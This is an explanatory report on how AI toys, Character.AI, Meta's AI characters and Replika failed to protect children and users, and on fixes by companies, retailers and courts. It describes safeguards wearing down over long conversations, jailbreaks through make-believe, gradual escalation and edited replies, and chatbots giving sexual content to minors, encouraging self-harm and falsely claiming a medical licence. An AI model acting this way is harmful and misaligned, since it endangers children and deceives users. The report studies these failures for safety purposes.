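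Much of the evidence on how well the safeguards in AI toys work comes from the US PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer group that publishes a toy safety report before Christmas each year. It tested AI toys for that report in 2025 and 2026. One of them, a bear called Kumma, did badly in the first test and much better in the second.

### Kumma in 2025

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, but one couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough to test. The other three were Curio's Grok, a plush rocket for ages 3 to 12 that is unrelated to X's chatbot; Miko 3, a robot on wheels for ages 5 to 10; and Kumma, which FoloToy shipped from China for $99. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner chose another model on a web page.

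The researchers asked about sex, drugs and violence early in a conversation, and again in conversations that lasted from ten minutes to an hour. Early on, all three toys mostly dodged these questions. Kumma tended to give a little information and then change the subject. When asked what cocaine was, Kumma called it a harmful drug and suggested talking about something fun.

Kumma behaved very differently in the longer conversations. One began with Peppa Pig and innocent ideas for a date. Then a researcher mentioned "kink", and Kumma explained the term, listed several kinds on request, and asked which sounded like the most fun. In other conversations, it went into more graphic detail and brought up sexual scenarios that the researchers had not mentioned.

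Kumma probably made this worse by often ending its replies with follow-up questions, which Murray and colleagues list among the ways the toys kept a conversation going. Such questions are harmless when the subject is dinosaurs, but here they encouraged the user to go further into a subject the bear should have dropped.

Kumma answered questions about dangerous objects even in short conversations. When a researcher asked where to find knives, it suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block, and added that it was important to ask an adult for help. When set to use a model from the French company Mistral, it said that matches were for grown-ups and then explained step by step how to light one.

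The other two toys did better in long conversations, for different reasons. Curio's Grok readily talked about Norse warriors dying in battle, but changed the subject when a researcher asked about having weapons. Miko 3 could barely hold a long conversation. When a researcher told it his favourite colour was blue and immediately asked what his favourite colour was, it couldn't tell him. Outside a special chat mode, it seemed to treat every question as a new conversation, as Bing Chat would have if Microsoft had capped its conversations at one turn. Users can't gradually wear down the safeguards of a toy like that, but its lack of memory also makes it a rather poor companion.

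### Which step repaired the bear

PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys. The National (2025) reported that the company changed Kumma after an internal safety audit. FoloToy reportedly moved the bear to another provider's model in the meantime, then brought it back with newer OpenAI models. *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (Daily Voice, 2026) reports that a year later, PIRG found that Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

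The halt in sales protected families who hadn't bought the bear yet, but it couldn't have changed what the bears already sold would say to children.

OpenAI's suspension could affect those bears too, because their default model ran on its servers. But a suspension works only while the toy company has no other supplier, and Kumma's owners could already choose another. Changing suppliers wasn't enough to make the bear safe either, since Mistral's model produced the instructions for lighting a match.

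The newer OpenAI models may have helped, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Curio's rocket also seems to have relied partly on OpenAI's technology in 2025 and it held up much better than Kumma. The difference was probably in the safeguards each company had added. Murray and colleagues noted that FoloToy, unlike some of its competitors, did not claim on its website to have robust guardrails.

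This makes the changes that followed the audit the most likely fix. The bear's ending a conversation also suggests a new rule or filter more than a more discreet model. But FoloToy changed the model and the safeguards within a short period, as Microsoft did with Bing, so outsiders can't separate the effects. I suspect the suspension mattered mainly because it gave FoloToy a strong reason to do the rest.

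In December 2025, PIRG got sexually explicit replies from the Smart AI Bunny, a toy made by the Chinese company Alilo. Alilo told NBC News that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review", but the bunny failed again in 2026. PIRG wrote that whatever fix Alilo had put in place was insufficient.

### Seven toys in 2026

For *Trouble in Toyland 2026*, PIRG's researchers again held long conversations with the toys and looked at privacy and parental controls. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote both reports, told the local broadcaster KERO in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that it took extended questioning to get past the safeguards of the two worst toys. At first, their replies took into account that the user was a child, but this stopped after about 20 minutes with the Alilo bunny and after 30 to 40 with the GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed animal.

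ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* (2026) adds results for several of the others.

| Toy | What PIRG found in 2026 |
|---|---|
| GoLabs AI Panda | Sexually explicit answers; a ten-point list of places to find knives; instructions for lighting a match |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Sexually explicit answers; places to find bleach, knives, batteries and plastic bags |
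| Ebloma ILY Yeti | Safeguards on mature subjects generally held; suggested places to find dangerous objects |
| FoloToy Kumma | Cut off inappropriate conversations, including long ones |
| Miko 3 | No longer clingy when the user leaves; parents can switch off the chatbot and keep the games |
| Curio Grok | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |
| Ropet Kamomo | Also listened whenever it was on; took photos unexpectedly, even in the mode meant to prevent this |

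Kumma's improvement may not extend to household dangers. Nina Harbison of PIRG's Maryland branch said that all seven toys told testers where to find potentially dangerous items such as matches, knives, bleach and batteries, according to *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao* (2026), a report on the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức. Instructions for lighting a match are worse than directions to the knives, because most five-year-olds already know where the knives are kept but may not know how to light a match.

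The panda also kept a long-term memory and could resume a conversation a month later. Once its safeguards had weakened, turning it off and on again did not restore them. A parent who switched it off after a bad reply might reasonably, but wrongly, think they had fixed the problem.

### Why a long talk weakens the rules

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its own models' safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Murray and colleagues quote this statement.

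The information that the user is a small child normally has to come from the toy company's system prompt. If the persona fades over a long conversation, as it did in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiments, the toy goes back to behaving like a chatbot for adults. A frank answer about sex may be acceptable for an adult. So the toy could give a child an unsuitable answer even if none of the model's safety training had degraded, because the instruction about the child had lost its influence.

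One reason is that the instruction becomes a smaller part of what the model has to process. If the system prompt contains S tokens and each exchange adds t more, then after n exchanges:

the prompt's share of the text = S / (S + nt)

The software sends the same prompt each time, followed by a conversation that keeps growing. In a hypothetical case where the prompt is 500 tokens long and each exchange adds 100, the prompt makes up 83% of the text after one exchange but only 8% after 60, which is about 20 minutes at three exchanges a minute. A model doesn't give every token equal weight, so the prompt's influence may not fall at the same rate.

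The content of the conversation also matters. As with Bing, one odd reply makes the next more likely, so a mildly frank answer can lead to a franker one. Users who approach a subject gradually exploit this, intentionally or not.

The times Cross gave are weaker evidence than they look, though, because a longer conversation also contains more questions. If a toy's safeguards never weakened but it answered 2% of improper questions by mistake, someone who asked three a minute would still have about a 70% chance of getting at least one bad reply within 20 minutes (1 − 0.98⁶⁰). To rule out this explanation, testers would have to ask a toy the same questions many times, both at the start of a conversation and after half an hour of harmless talk.

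The panda began giving bad replies only after half an hour or more and kept giving them after a restart, which suggests that the remembered conversation was the cause. Chance is a poor explanation because random failures would have been mixed with refusals from the beginning.

Some of these failures should be easy to prevent. A toy for three-year-olds never needs to use bondage terms, and a list of banned words enforced by ordinary code works equally well however long the child talks. It would have caught several of the replies that PIRG published. The word "knife" is harder to ban because it comes up in stories and recipes, and a toy may need to mention matches to warn a child about them. This may be why some toys now handle sex better than household dangers.

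### Do failures count if adults provoked them?

Toy companies can fairly object that a three-year-old won't question a toy panda about sex for 40 minutes. Meta has made a similar complaint about adults who tested its AI characters. Murray and colleagues concede part of this in their report, writing that a child is unlikely to bring up the word "kink" or ask follow-up questions as the researchers did. They say much the same about another Curio toy, which revealed where to find bleach and guns only after someone pressed it hard.

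PIRG's tests can't show how often children hear such replies, and nobody seems to have measured it. The objection is therefore a good answer to any claim that children hear them often, but it is a much weaker defence of the toys.

Children may talk to a toy for a long time. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, tested three AI toys and judged 27% of their outputs unsuitable. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) also mentions a limit of 30 hours a month on free use, or about an hour a day. A company would have little reason to set a limit that high if it expected children to lose interest within minutes, though the limit doesn't show how long they actually play.

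Cross pointed out that the panda's memory could carry over context from an adult or an older sibling to a younger child who played with it later. A twelve-year-old might well spend 40 minutes trying to make the panda say something rude, much as players did with Darth Vader in Fortnite. The effects in Fortnite usually ended with the session, but the panda might later repeat the rude material to a four-year-old.

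Many of the bad answers needed little or no pressing. With the user's age set to five, Miko 3 told researchers in 2025 that matches might be in a kitchen drawer or near the fireplace. It also sometimes misheard its own name as that of a violent video game and started to discuss the game without being asked about it. WSOC-TV's *Amazon pulls AI toys until proven safe* (2026) reports that an Atlanta television reporter asked a toy where the matches were in his house. The toy declined to answer, then told him and asked if he wanted to learn more about how matches work.

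NBC News ran its own tests of AI toys in two successive years. NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* covers the first tests, in December 2025. One of the toys, Miiloo from the Chinese company Miriat, gave detailed instructions for lighting matches and sharpening knives, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand*.

In November 2026 NBC tested the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a $160 plush cat for ages three and up whose maker said it used ChatGPT. HeadTopics' *Walmart, Target and Macy's Remove Contixo AI Pixie-Paw After Graphic Abuse Reports* says that the cat readily gave graphic details when reporters asked about the worst moments in history. When they asked about the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar, its summary mentioned rape, and it explained gang rape in response to a follow-up question. As IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After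 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers* (2026) notes, adult researchers prompted these replies, and no three-year-old is known to have heard them. But the replies took only a few direct questions, not 40 minutes of pressure. They might have been suitable in an encyclopedia, and a general model may give the same answers inside a children's toy.

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute put more than 600 prompts to five toys from Amazon late in 2026, and all five failed. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon pulls most children’s AI toys and tightens rules for sellers* reports that most of the toys turned away a plain question about sex or violence, but in games of make-believe, some went into sexual detail and some played out violence. Adults deliberately use fiction to jailbreak chatbots. Because small children play make-believe all day, safeguards that work only on direct questions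 are badly suited to a toy.

PIRG's staff differ a little on how hard it was to get bad results from the toys. Danny Katz, who runs its Colorado branch, said in Denver7's *Are AI toys safe for kids?* that it hadn't been that difficult with some toys, while Cross stressed the extended questioning. They were probably describing different kinds of bad results, since Katz included clinginess and inaccurate answers and Cross was talking about sexually explicit content.

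Most users of shop chatbots and game characters are adults or teenagers, who can recognise a strange reply and laugh at it. In OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), Rachel Franz, who works on early childhood at the advocacy group Fairplay, called it "ridiculous to expect young children to avoid potential harm". So I think provoked failures are good evidence that a company's claim to have made a toy safe for three-year-olds isn't true, though they are weak evidence of how often children come to harm.

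### What the model providers allowed

OpenAI told PIRG in 2025 that children under 13 may not use its models, yet it let toy companies use them in products for younger children. When PIRG asked about this, OpenAI pointed to usage policies that require those companies to keep minors safe. It also said that it offered the companies tools for detecting harmful content and monitored its services for violations. PIRG couldn't determine whether the companies had to use those tools. In FoloToy's case, OpenAI acted only after PIRG published its results.

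PIRG looked further into this in March 2026 and found more than 20 toys that used OpenAI's technology, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. Some toys used Google's Gemini models, although Google's terms for developers forbid their use in products for people under 18. PIRG's researchers also built simulated teddy-bear chatbots on three major platforms, each in under 15 minutes and with very little vetting.

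Cross wants providers to vet the developers who put their models in toys. Providers are well placed to do this because they can cut off every copy of a toy at once, including those already sold. Vetting by one provider would do less good if a rejected company could quickly sign up with another. Providers would also have to test toys in long conversations and pretend play, since a toy like the panda could pass a short test with direct questions.

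### What the shops did

Retailers acted toy by toy at first. After PIRG shared its 2026 findings, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed listings for the toys it had flagged. Walmart, Target and Macy's dropped the Pixie-Paw after NBC's test. Within five days of Common Sense Media's first results, Amazon removed all five toys the group had tested. Each removal followed an outside test, so toys without one stayed on sale.

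On 23 November, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for children until independent tests showed the toys were safe. The groups had counted over 50 such toys on Amazon's American site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but gave its age setting as 16 to 18.

By early December, Amazon had switched to requiring brands to get its approval before selling AI toys in its store, and it is removing toys sold without that approval. *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) compares this to the screening Amazon might normally reserve for fire extinguishers and life jackets.

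The rule covers any children's product that uses generative AI to respond to a child's voice, text or drawings, even if parents can switch the AI off. It also covers products labelled for ages 14 and up if the seller designs or markets them for younger children, which closes the gap the coalition had found in the listings. 24tv.ua's *Amazon прибирає з продажу іграшки зі штучним інтелектом через загрози для дітей* (2026), relaying a Mashable report, lists the main conditions: the toy must suit the child's age, comply with privacy law, obtain parental consent where the law requires it, and let parents control the child's activity and data.

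These conditions don't specify how a brand must prove that its toy suits a child's age. If Amazon accepts a short demonstration, both the bunny and the panda might pass. The approval may also go out of date, because a toy company can change the model on its servers without touching the toy.

The rule covers many more toys than the ones that failed. Amazon removed products from eight brands, including Miko, which Cross had just credited with significant improvements. This is hard on a company that fixed its product, though the company can apply for approval. Amazon still sells AI companions for adults, so a parent could buy one of those for a child.

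Amazon's conditions also don't apply to toys sold elsewhere, and in 2025 FoloToy sold Kumma through its own website. New York and California have passed temporary bans on some AI toys, and these apply regardless of which shop sells the toys.

The coalition also asked Amazon and eBay to warn families who had already bought the toys and to offer refunds. Removing a listing does not change the toys already sold. A family can return the toy or switch off its chatbot, but only the toy company or its model provider can change how it replies.

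## Character.AI and Meta's AI characters: from filtering replies to shutting out minors

Character.AI, a website and app where people chat with invented characters, is harder to supervise than a talking bear that a parent can switch off, because for years a teenager could join by typing in a birth date. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, put similar characters into apps that many teenagers already used. Both companies first tried to control what their characters said, but by early 2026 both had decided to stop minors from chatting with them.

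### Characters written by their users

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. According to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, a user sets a character's name, voice, description and greeting, and can publish it for others to talk to. The company had its own models and app, but users created the personas, and there were far too many for staff to read.

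The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that Character.AI removed Darth Vader, Elsa and other Disney characters after Disney sent it a legal letter in 2025, the same year Disney licensed an official Vader to Fortnite. Character.AI claimed more than 20 million monthly users in October 2026. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) gives a lower figure of 12 million, who spend an average of two hours a day on the service.

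Character.AI bans sexual content and filters replies that look explicit. Users began complaining about this filter within months of the site's opening in 2022. Some wanted erotic role-play, and others said the filter also cut off kisses and fight scenes in ordinary stories. They swapped advice on Reddit about hinting at blocked content or building up to it slowly. Some used the site's edit function to rewrite a character's reply, and the model then continued as if the character had said the new line.

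Other users left Character.AI. Volunteers released Pygmalion, an open model for role-play that people could run on their own computers, and in 2023 a site called Janitor AI opened with far looser rules on sex. Nobody seems to have counted how many people moved for this reason, or how many were minors. Character.AI's later changes did not affect those who had moved.

A filter for explicit language also lets a lot through, such as a character telling a user every night that it loves and misses him.

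### What Megan Garcia alleged

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in early 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. According to the lawsuit, he felt he was in love with a chatbot named after the Game of Thrones character Daenerys Targaryen.

Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Garcia's main claims were that the company had no proper measures to prevent her son's relationship with the bot, which led him to withdraw from his family, and that it did not respond adequately when he began to express thoughts of self-harm. According to court documents, he was messaging the bot in the moments before his death, and it encouraged him to "come home" to it.

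Character.AI told reporters in 2024 that its own investigation had found that Setzer rewrote some of the replies to make them explicit, including the most graphic ones. No court examined that claim. If it is true, it answers part of the complaint about sexual content, though the company should have expected a 14-year-old to use the edit function it gave him. It doesn't answer the complaints about the relationship or the lack of help, because a chatbot can tell a user to "come home" without the user bypassing a filter.

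Garcia has concentrated on the product's design. In her testimony to the US Senate (Garcia, 2025), she objected to features such as a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". The company would also advertise a long memory, since a companion is less appealing if it forgets its user every day.

### What the court ruled and what it never reached

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US, covered its chatbots' output. Judge Anne Conway refused on 21 May 2025. She said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center. She also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive that output, and she let the claims against Google go ahead.

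The title of Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) overstates the ruling, since the judge left that question open. The free-speech group FIRE criticised her analysis as cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Garcia's lawyers were delighted, and Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) says the judge had reached the core issue of whether the language model behind the characters is a defective product.

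Her order treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app itself, not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. On that reasoning, a missing age check could be a defect, while a cruel or seductive sentence might not be. The distinction gives a company a legal reason to work on access and design as well as wording. It is also hard to apply to a language model, because the model's sentences result from its design.

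The case settled before reaching a jury. A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that the defendants had agreed to settle with Garcia, and they also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or, with good cause, reopen the case. Character.AI and the families' law firm later said in a joint statement, reported by ABC 17 News, that they would keep working together on youth safety.

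A settlement isn't an admission, so it remains unproven that the chatbot caused Setzer's death or that a particular safeguard would have prevented it. FIRE notes that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The settlement therefore removed the most obvious chance for a higher court to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech.

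### The states sue

Kentucky became the first state to sue a chatbot company when it sued Character.AI in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Its attorney general filed an uncensored version of the complaint in October. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes chats from 2025 in which one character insulted a user's appearance and recommended starvation, and another encouraged someone who was considering self-harm.

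Reuters notes that the circumstances of those chats are unclear, and an investigator may have provoked some of them. In March 2025, however, a user complained to the company's help centre that a character had turned aggressive and told the user to jump off a bridge. This user probably wasn't trying to make the character misbehave, since people who do that don't usually report it to customer support.

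In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) tried to reproduce the behaviour but couldn't. That fits with Character.AI having improved its safeguards since 2025, but one reporter's test is weak evidence because users write the characters and some people talk to them for months.

Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a chatbot that had allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in the state and supplied a fake licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. A filter for sexual or violent language would not catch this kind of failure.

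The cases mix several problems, and only one of them is clearly a jailbreak:

| Reported or alleged conversation | Did the user have to defeat a safeguard? | Repair that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| A user rewrites replies to make them explicit | Yes | Remove the edit function, or filter the edited text |
| A character professes love to a teenager for months | No | Limits on romance, on time, or on who may chat |
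| A character carries on when a user mentions suicide | No | Detect the signs and direct the user to help |
| A character claims a medical licence | No | Check personas, and block such claims |
| A character encourages self-harm | Unclear in most of Kentucky's examples | A better model and a filter on replies |

### From a gentler model to no chat

Character.AI's first major fix was a separate model for users under 18, which it announced in December 2024, two months after Garcia sued. The model was more conservative about romance and other sensitive subjects, with stricter filters on both the user's messages and the replies. The company also stopped minors from editing the chatbot's replies, which it said Setzer had done.

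In March 2025 Character.AI added a weekly email telling parents how long their child had spent on the site and which characters the child had talked to most, but not what was said in the chats. The teenager had to enter the parent's address first, so the tool depended on the teenager's cooperation.

Neither step ended the harmful conversations. *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats* (Ryan, 2026) cites a test that found 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours on accounts registered to children, or about one every four and a half minutes. Ryan attributes the test to New York's attorney general, but two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, published the same figures in September 2025, so the attribution is probably a mistake. Adults ran the test, and as with the toys, it is debatable whether failures that testers provoke should count, though at that rate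 the testers can't have needed long to provoke them.

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI stopped trying to fix teenagers' chats and announced that it would end "open-ended" chats for users under 18 by 25 November, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025). Until then, it limited these users to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit gradually. If Infobae's average holds for teenagers, the initial limit affected only the heavier users.

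In a statement quoted in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, the company called these steps "extraordinary" and more conservative than its competitors'. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. In a complaint published by its Attorney General, Kentucky objects that the ban covers only open-ended chat and leaves a feature called Stories open to minors.

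How much that matters depends on how freely a teenager can steer a story. A teenager who can only pick from a few choices at each step has little room to coax a character into anything and no way to confide in it, but one who can type anything is effectively still chatting.

### Meta's celebrity voices and its written rules

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that, in hundreds of test conversations over several months, Meta's chatbot and characters made by users would engage in sexual role-play, including with testers who said they were minors. Meta had licensed the voices of actors including John Cena, Kristen Bell and Judi Dench for its chatbot, and in one conversation a bot with Cena's voice engaged in sexual role-play with a tester posing as a 14-year-old girl. According to the Journal, Meta had assured the actors that it would prevent this use of their voices. Like James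 Earl Jones's family with Vader, the actors relied on the company's guardrails to prevent uses they had not agreed to.

Meta replied that the use the Journal described was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". It estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of the replies that users under 18 received in a 30-day period. It is hard to tell from that percentage how many teenagers saw sexual content. If minors received 100 million replies in that month, 0.02% would be 20,000 replies. The figure also depends on what Meta counted as sexual.

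Even so, Meta blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with its main chatbot and sharply restricted explicit talk in the celebrities' voices. The Journal found that the chatbot would still play romantic scenes with users who said they were underage.

Meta's own rules allowed some of this. The Journal reported that Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Then in August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what Meta's chatbots could say. It prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable but allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Meta confirmed that the document was real, said the examples allowing such conversations were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

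The document weakens Meta's complaint that the tests were manufactured. Meta's written standards permitted bots to have romantic conversations with teenagers, so a teenager who had one would not have bypassed any safeguard, though perhaps few would ever have pushed a bot as far as the Journal's testers did. A patch against clever prompts can't prevent conversations that the filter's instructions describe as acceptable.

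That month 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children's safety. In their letter, published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2025), they noted that the Reuters investigation also covered rules that let chatbots make false statements and demean people, but left those issues for later. Meta then said it was training its chatbots to avoid romance, self-harm and eating disorders in conversations with teenagers, and would limit which characters teenagers could use. In October it announced controls that would let parents turn off private chats with characters.

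In January 2026 Meta went further and said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters on all its apps until a new version was ready. It kept its general assistant open to them. Meta said the suspension would cover people who had given a teenager's birth date, as well as people who claimed to be adults but whom its software identified as likely teenagers.

### How well an age check works

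To identify minors, Character.AI combines its own model with outside services such as the identity verifier Persona, according to Windows Report's *Character.AI to End Open-Ended Chats for Teen Users by November 25*. The model estimates a user's age partly from the kinds of characters they talk to, according to a Verge report reposted by TechYes.

That is convenient for adults, who don't have to prove their age unless the model flags them as possible minors. But a user's choice of characters is a rather unreliable sign of age. The model may mistake a 15-year-old who prefers vampires to schoolchildren for an adult, or a 40-year-old who talks to cartoon characters for a child.

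The errors add up even when the model is fairly good. Let q be the share of users who are minors, s the share of minors the model catches, and f the share of adults it wrongly flags. Then:

adults' share of everyone flagged = f(1 − q) / [sq + f(1 − q)]

Suppose q is 10%, s is 90% and f is 5%. Out of 1,000 users, the model flags 90 of the 100 minors and 45 of the 900 adults. One in three people it flags is an adult who must prove their age, and the ten minors it misses can keep chatting. If the company makes the model stricter to catch those ten, the model will also flag more adults.

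The 10% comes from court figures, but the error rates are invented, because neither company seems to have published its own. In November 2026, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* reported more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The second figure counts only users who gave an age under 18, so it leaves out minors who claimed to be adults, and it doesn't show how many of the accounts were still active.

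Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised the ban, while others questioned how the checks would work. Kentucky alleges in its complaint that the company's age gates and filters are ineffective or easy to bypass. Evidence from other services gives this claim some support. In July 2025 The Verge got past a face scan on Discord, a chat service, by holding up a video game character whose expression the player can change. Discord's scan isn't Character.AI's, so this shows only that such a check can fail badly. A teenager may also be able to get through by using an older sibling's face or account.

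Minors who get past the age check may be worse off than before, because they get the model meant for adults. The separate model for teenagers protected at least those who gave their real age.

The age check now also affects which users' data can be sold. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and on 2 December it named Smirks and Pangs, a newly formed company, as the winning bidder for its app, models and adult users' chats. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. But a 15-year-old who registered as 19 and got past the age model counts as an adult, so that teenager's chats would be sold too.

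According to Infobae, the states told the court that the chats include disclosures of self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and that the contract wouldn't oblige the buyer to honour the old privacy policy. Character.AI says the buyer will keep its standards. The sale still needed a judge's approval, and a hearing was set for 7 and 8 December.

The evidence doesn't establish that banning teenagers caused the bankruptcy. Character.AI blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", and Ryan traces the decline to the founders' return to Google in 2024. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports losses of $8 million to $9 million a month, without specifying how much came from lost users and how much from legal fees.

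### Why companies turn to the door

The harm Garcia described built up over months of affectionate messages, and a filter that checks messages one at a time would let most of them through. Filtering out that harm would require a company to decide how much affection from a machine is too much for a 14-year-old and enforce that limit across every persona its users invent, so it is much simpler to bar 14-year-olds from these conversations.

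An access rule is also easier to explain to a court or a worried parent. A company can't honestly promise that no character will ever say something terrible, but it can say that it doesn't let minors chat and show how it enforces that. The company also avoids running a second model for minors, who are a legal risk and probably pay less than adults.

The ban ends teenagers' harmless conversations along with the dangerous ones. Many used the characters to write stories, practise a language or talk through a bad day. Some lost characters they had talked to daily, and adults have described a similar loss after such changes to other AI companions. Some of these teenagers will presumably go to services with weaker safeguards or none, as users did when they tired of the filter. Nobody has published figures on whether the ban prevented more harm than it moved to other services.

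Adults keep their characters but may have to show an identity document or their face to an unfamiliar company, and hackers could steal that data. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into an outside support firm and might have obtained photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users, who had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age.

The age limit does not protect adults. Duffy notes that users and mental health experts have warned of chatbots contributing to delusions and isolation among adults. For these users, Character.AI still relies on older kinds of fixes. In 2026 it announced closer monitoring of conversations and better links to support for anyone who expresses thoughts of suicide. These measures would apply to adults as well as to minors who got past the age check.

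## Replika and GPT-4o: when the repair hurts the users

In February 2023, the American company Luka changed its companion app Replika without warning, and adult users experienced a loss like the one Character.AI's teenagers later did.

### What Luka sold and what it removed

A Replika user talks to one companion and can customise its looks and personality. Basic conversation was free. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that a subscription, at $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, let users make the companion a partner or spouse. The subscription also included erotic role-play, in which the companion flirted and exchanged sexual messages. Roughly half of users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Luka's website and the app stores presented Replika as a way to improve mood, calm anxiety and work towards goals such as finding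 love.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, objected that children could get sexual replies. Its order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, found that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. The app didn't block users even when they said they were underage. Luka's terms banned children under 13 and required a parent's permission for anyone under 18. The Garante told Luka to immediately stop processing the data of users in Italy and to report within 20 days what it had done.

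The order applied only to Italy and did not require Luka to end erotic role-play. De Freitas and colleagues write that Luka responded by strengthening its age checks and removing the feature worldwide. They date the change to 3 February, one day after the order, so Luka may already have been preparing it.

Companions that had joined in sexual scenes now replied "let's change the subject". Users wrote about heartbreak and sudden rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Some users who had never paid for erotic role-play also said their companion's personality had changed, which suggests the repair affected more than sexual messages.

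On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February go back to the old version. Its chief executive said the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". The sign-up cutoff was a poor substitute for an age check, because it excluded adults who joined later and could have given erotic role-play back to a 15-year-old who had joined in January, unless the new checks caught them.

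The Garante later fined Luka €5 million in its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*. According to a summary by the European Data Protection Board, Luka had failed to identify a legal basis for processing users' data and had an inadequate privacy policy. In its press release, the Garante announced a new investigation into how the company had trained its model and noted that a court challenge to the fine was pending. The violations predated the update, so the fine did not penalize Luka for how the removal affected attached users.

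### What the Reddit posts measure

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 users made in January and February 2023 on Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. They used software to classify each post as positive, negative or neutral and to search for words about mental health.

| Measure | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
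| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with mental health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

After the update, negative posts rose from about 25% to 38% of the total. The share is more informative than the count because people also posted much more. The researchers found no such rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general can explain it.

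The researchers also read 100 posts that the software had classified as sad. In 60, users linked their sadness to changes in the companion, and in 40, to losing it altogether. Many posts classified as joyful turned out to contain jokes, fond memories or ways around the new filter.

The figures are good evidence that users felt they had lost a particular companion, not just a feature they had paid for. They are much weaker evidence of harm to mental health. Only 63 posts in nearly four weeks contained the relevant terms, and a post can't establish a diagnosis. Upset people were also more likely to post than people who didn't mind.

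The data can't show lasting harm. De Freitas and colleagues report that the negativity lasted nearly a month, but that was as long as they could have observed it, because their data end on 28 February. They couldn't see whether users recovered later or whether the restoration in March helped. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey from the same research, taken shortly after the update. Users who thought their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health, but people who already felt bad may have been more likely to see a change.

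In another of the surveys, 120 Replika users imagined losing various things for good and rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn each one. Replika averaged 64, above a favourite game character at 55 but below a pet at 75. The researchers recruited these people from Replika's online communities, so casual users would probably give lower scores.

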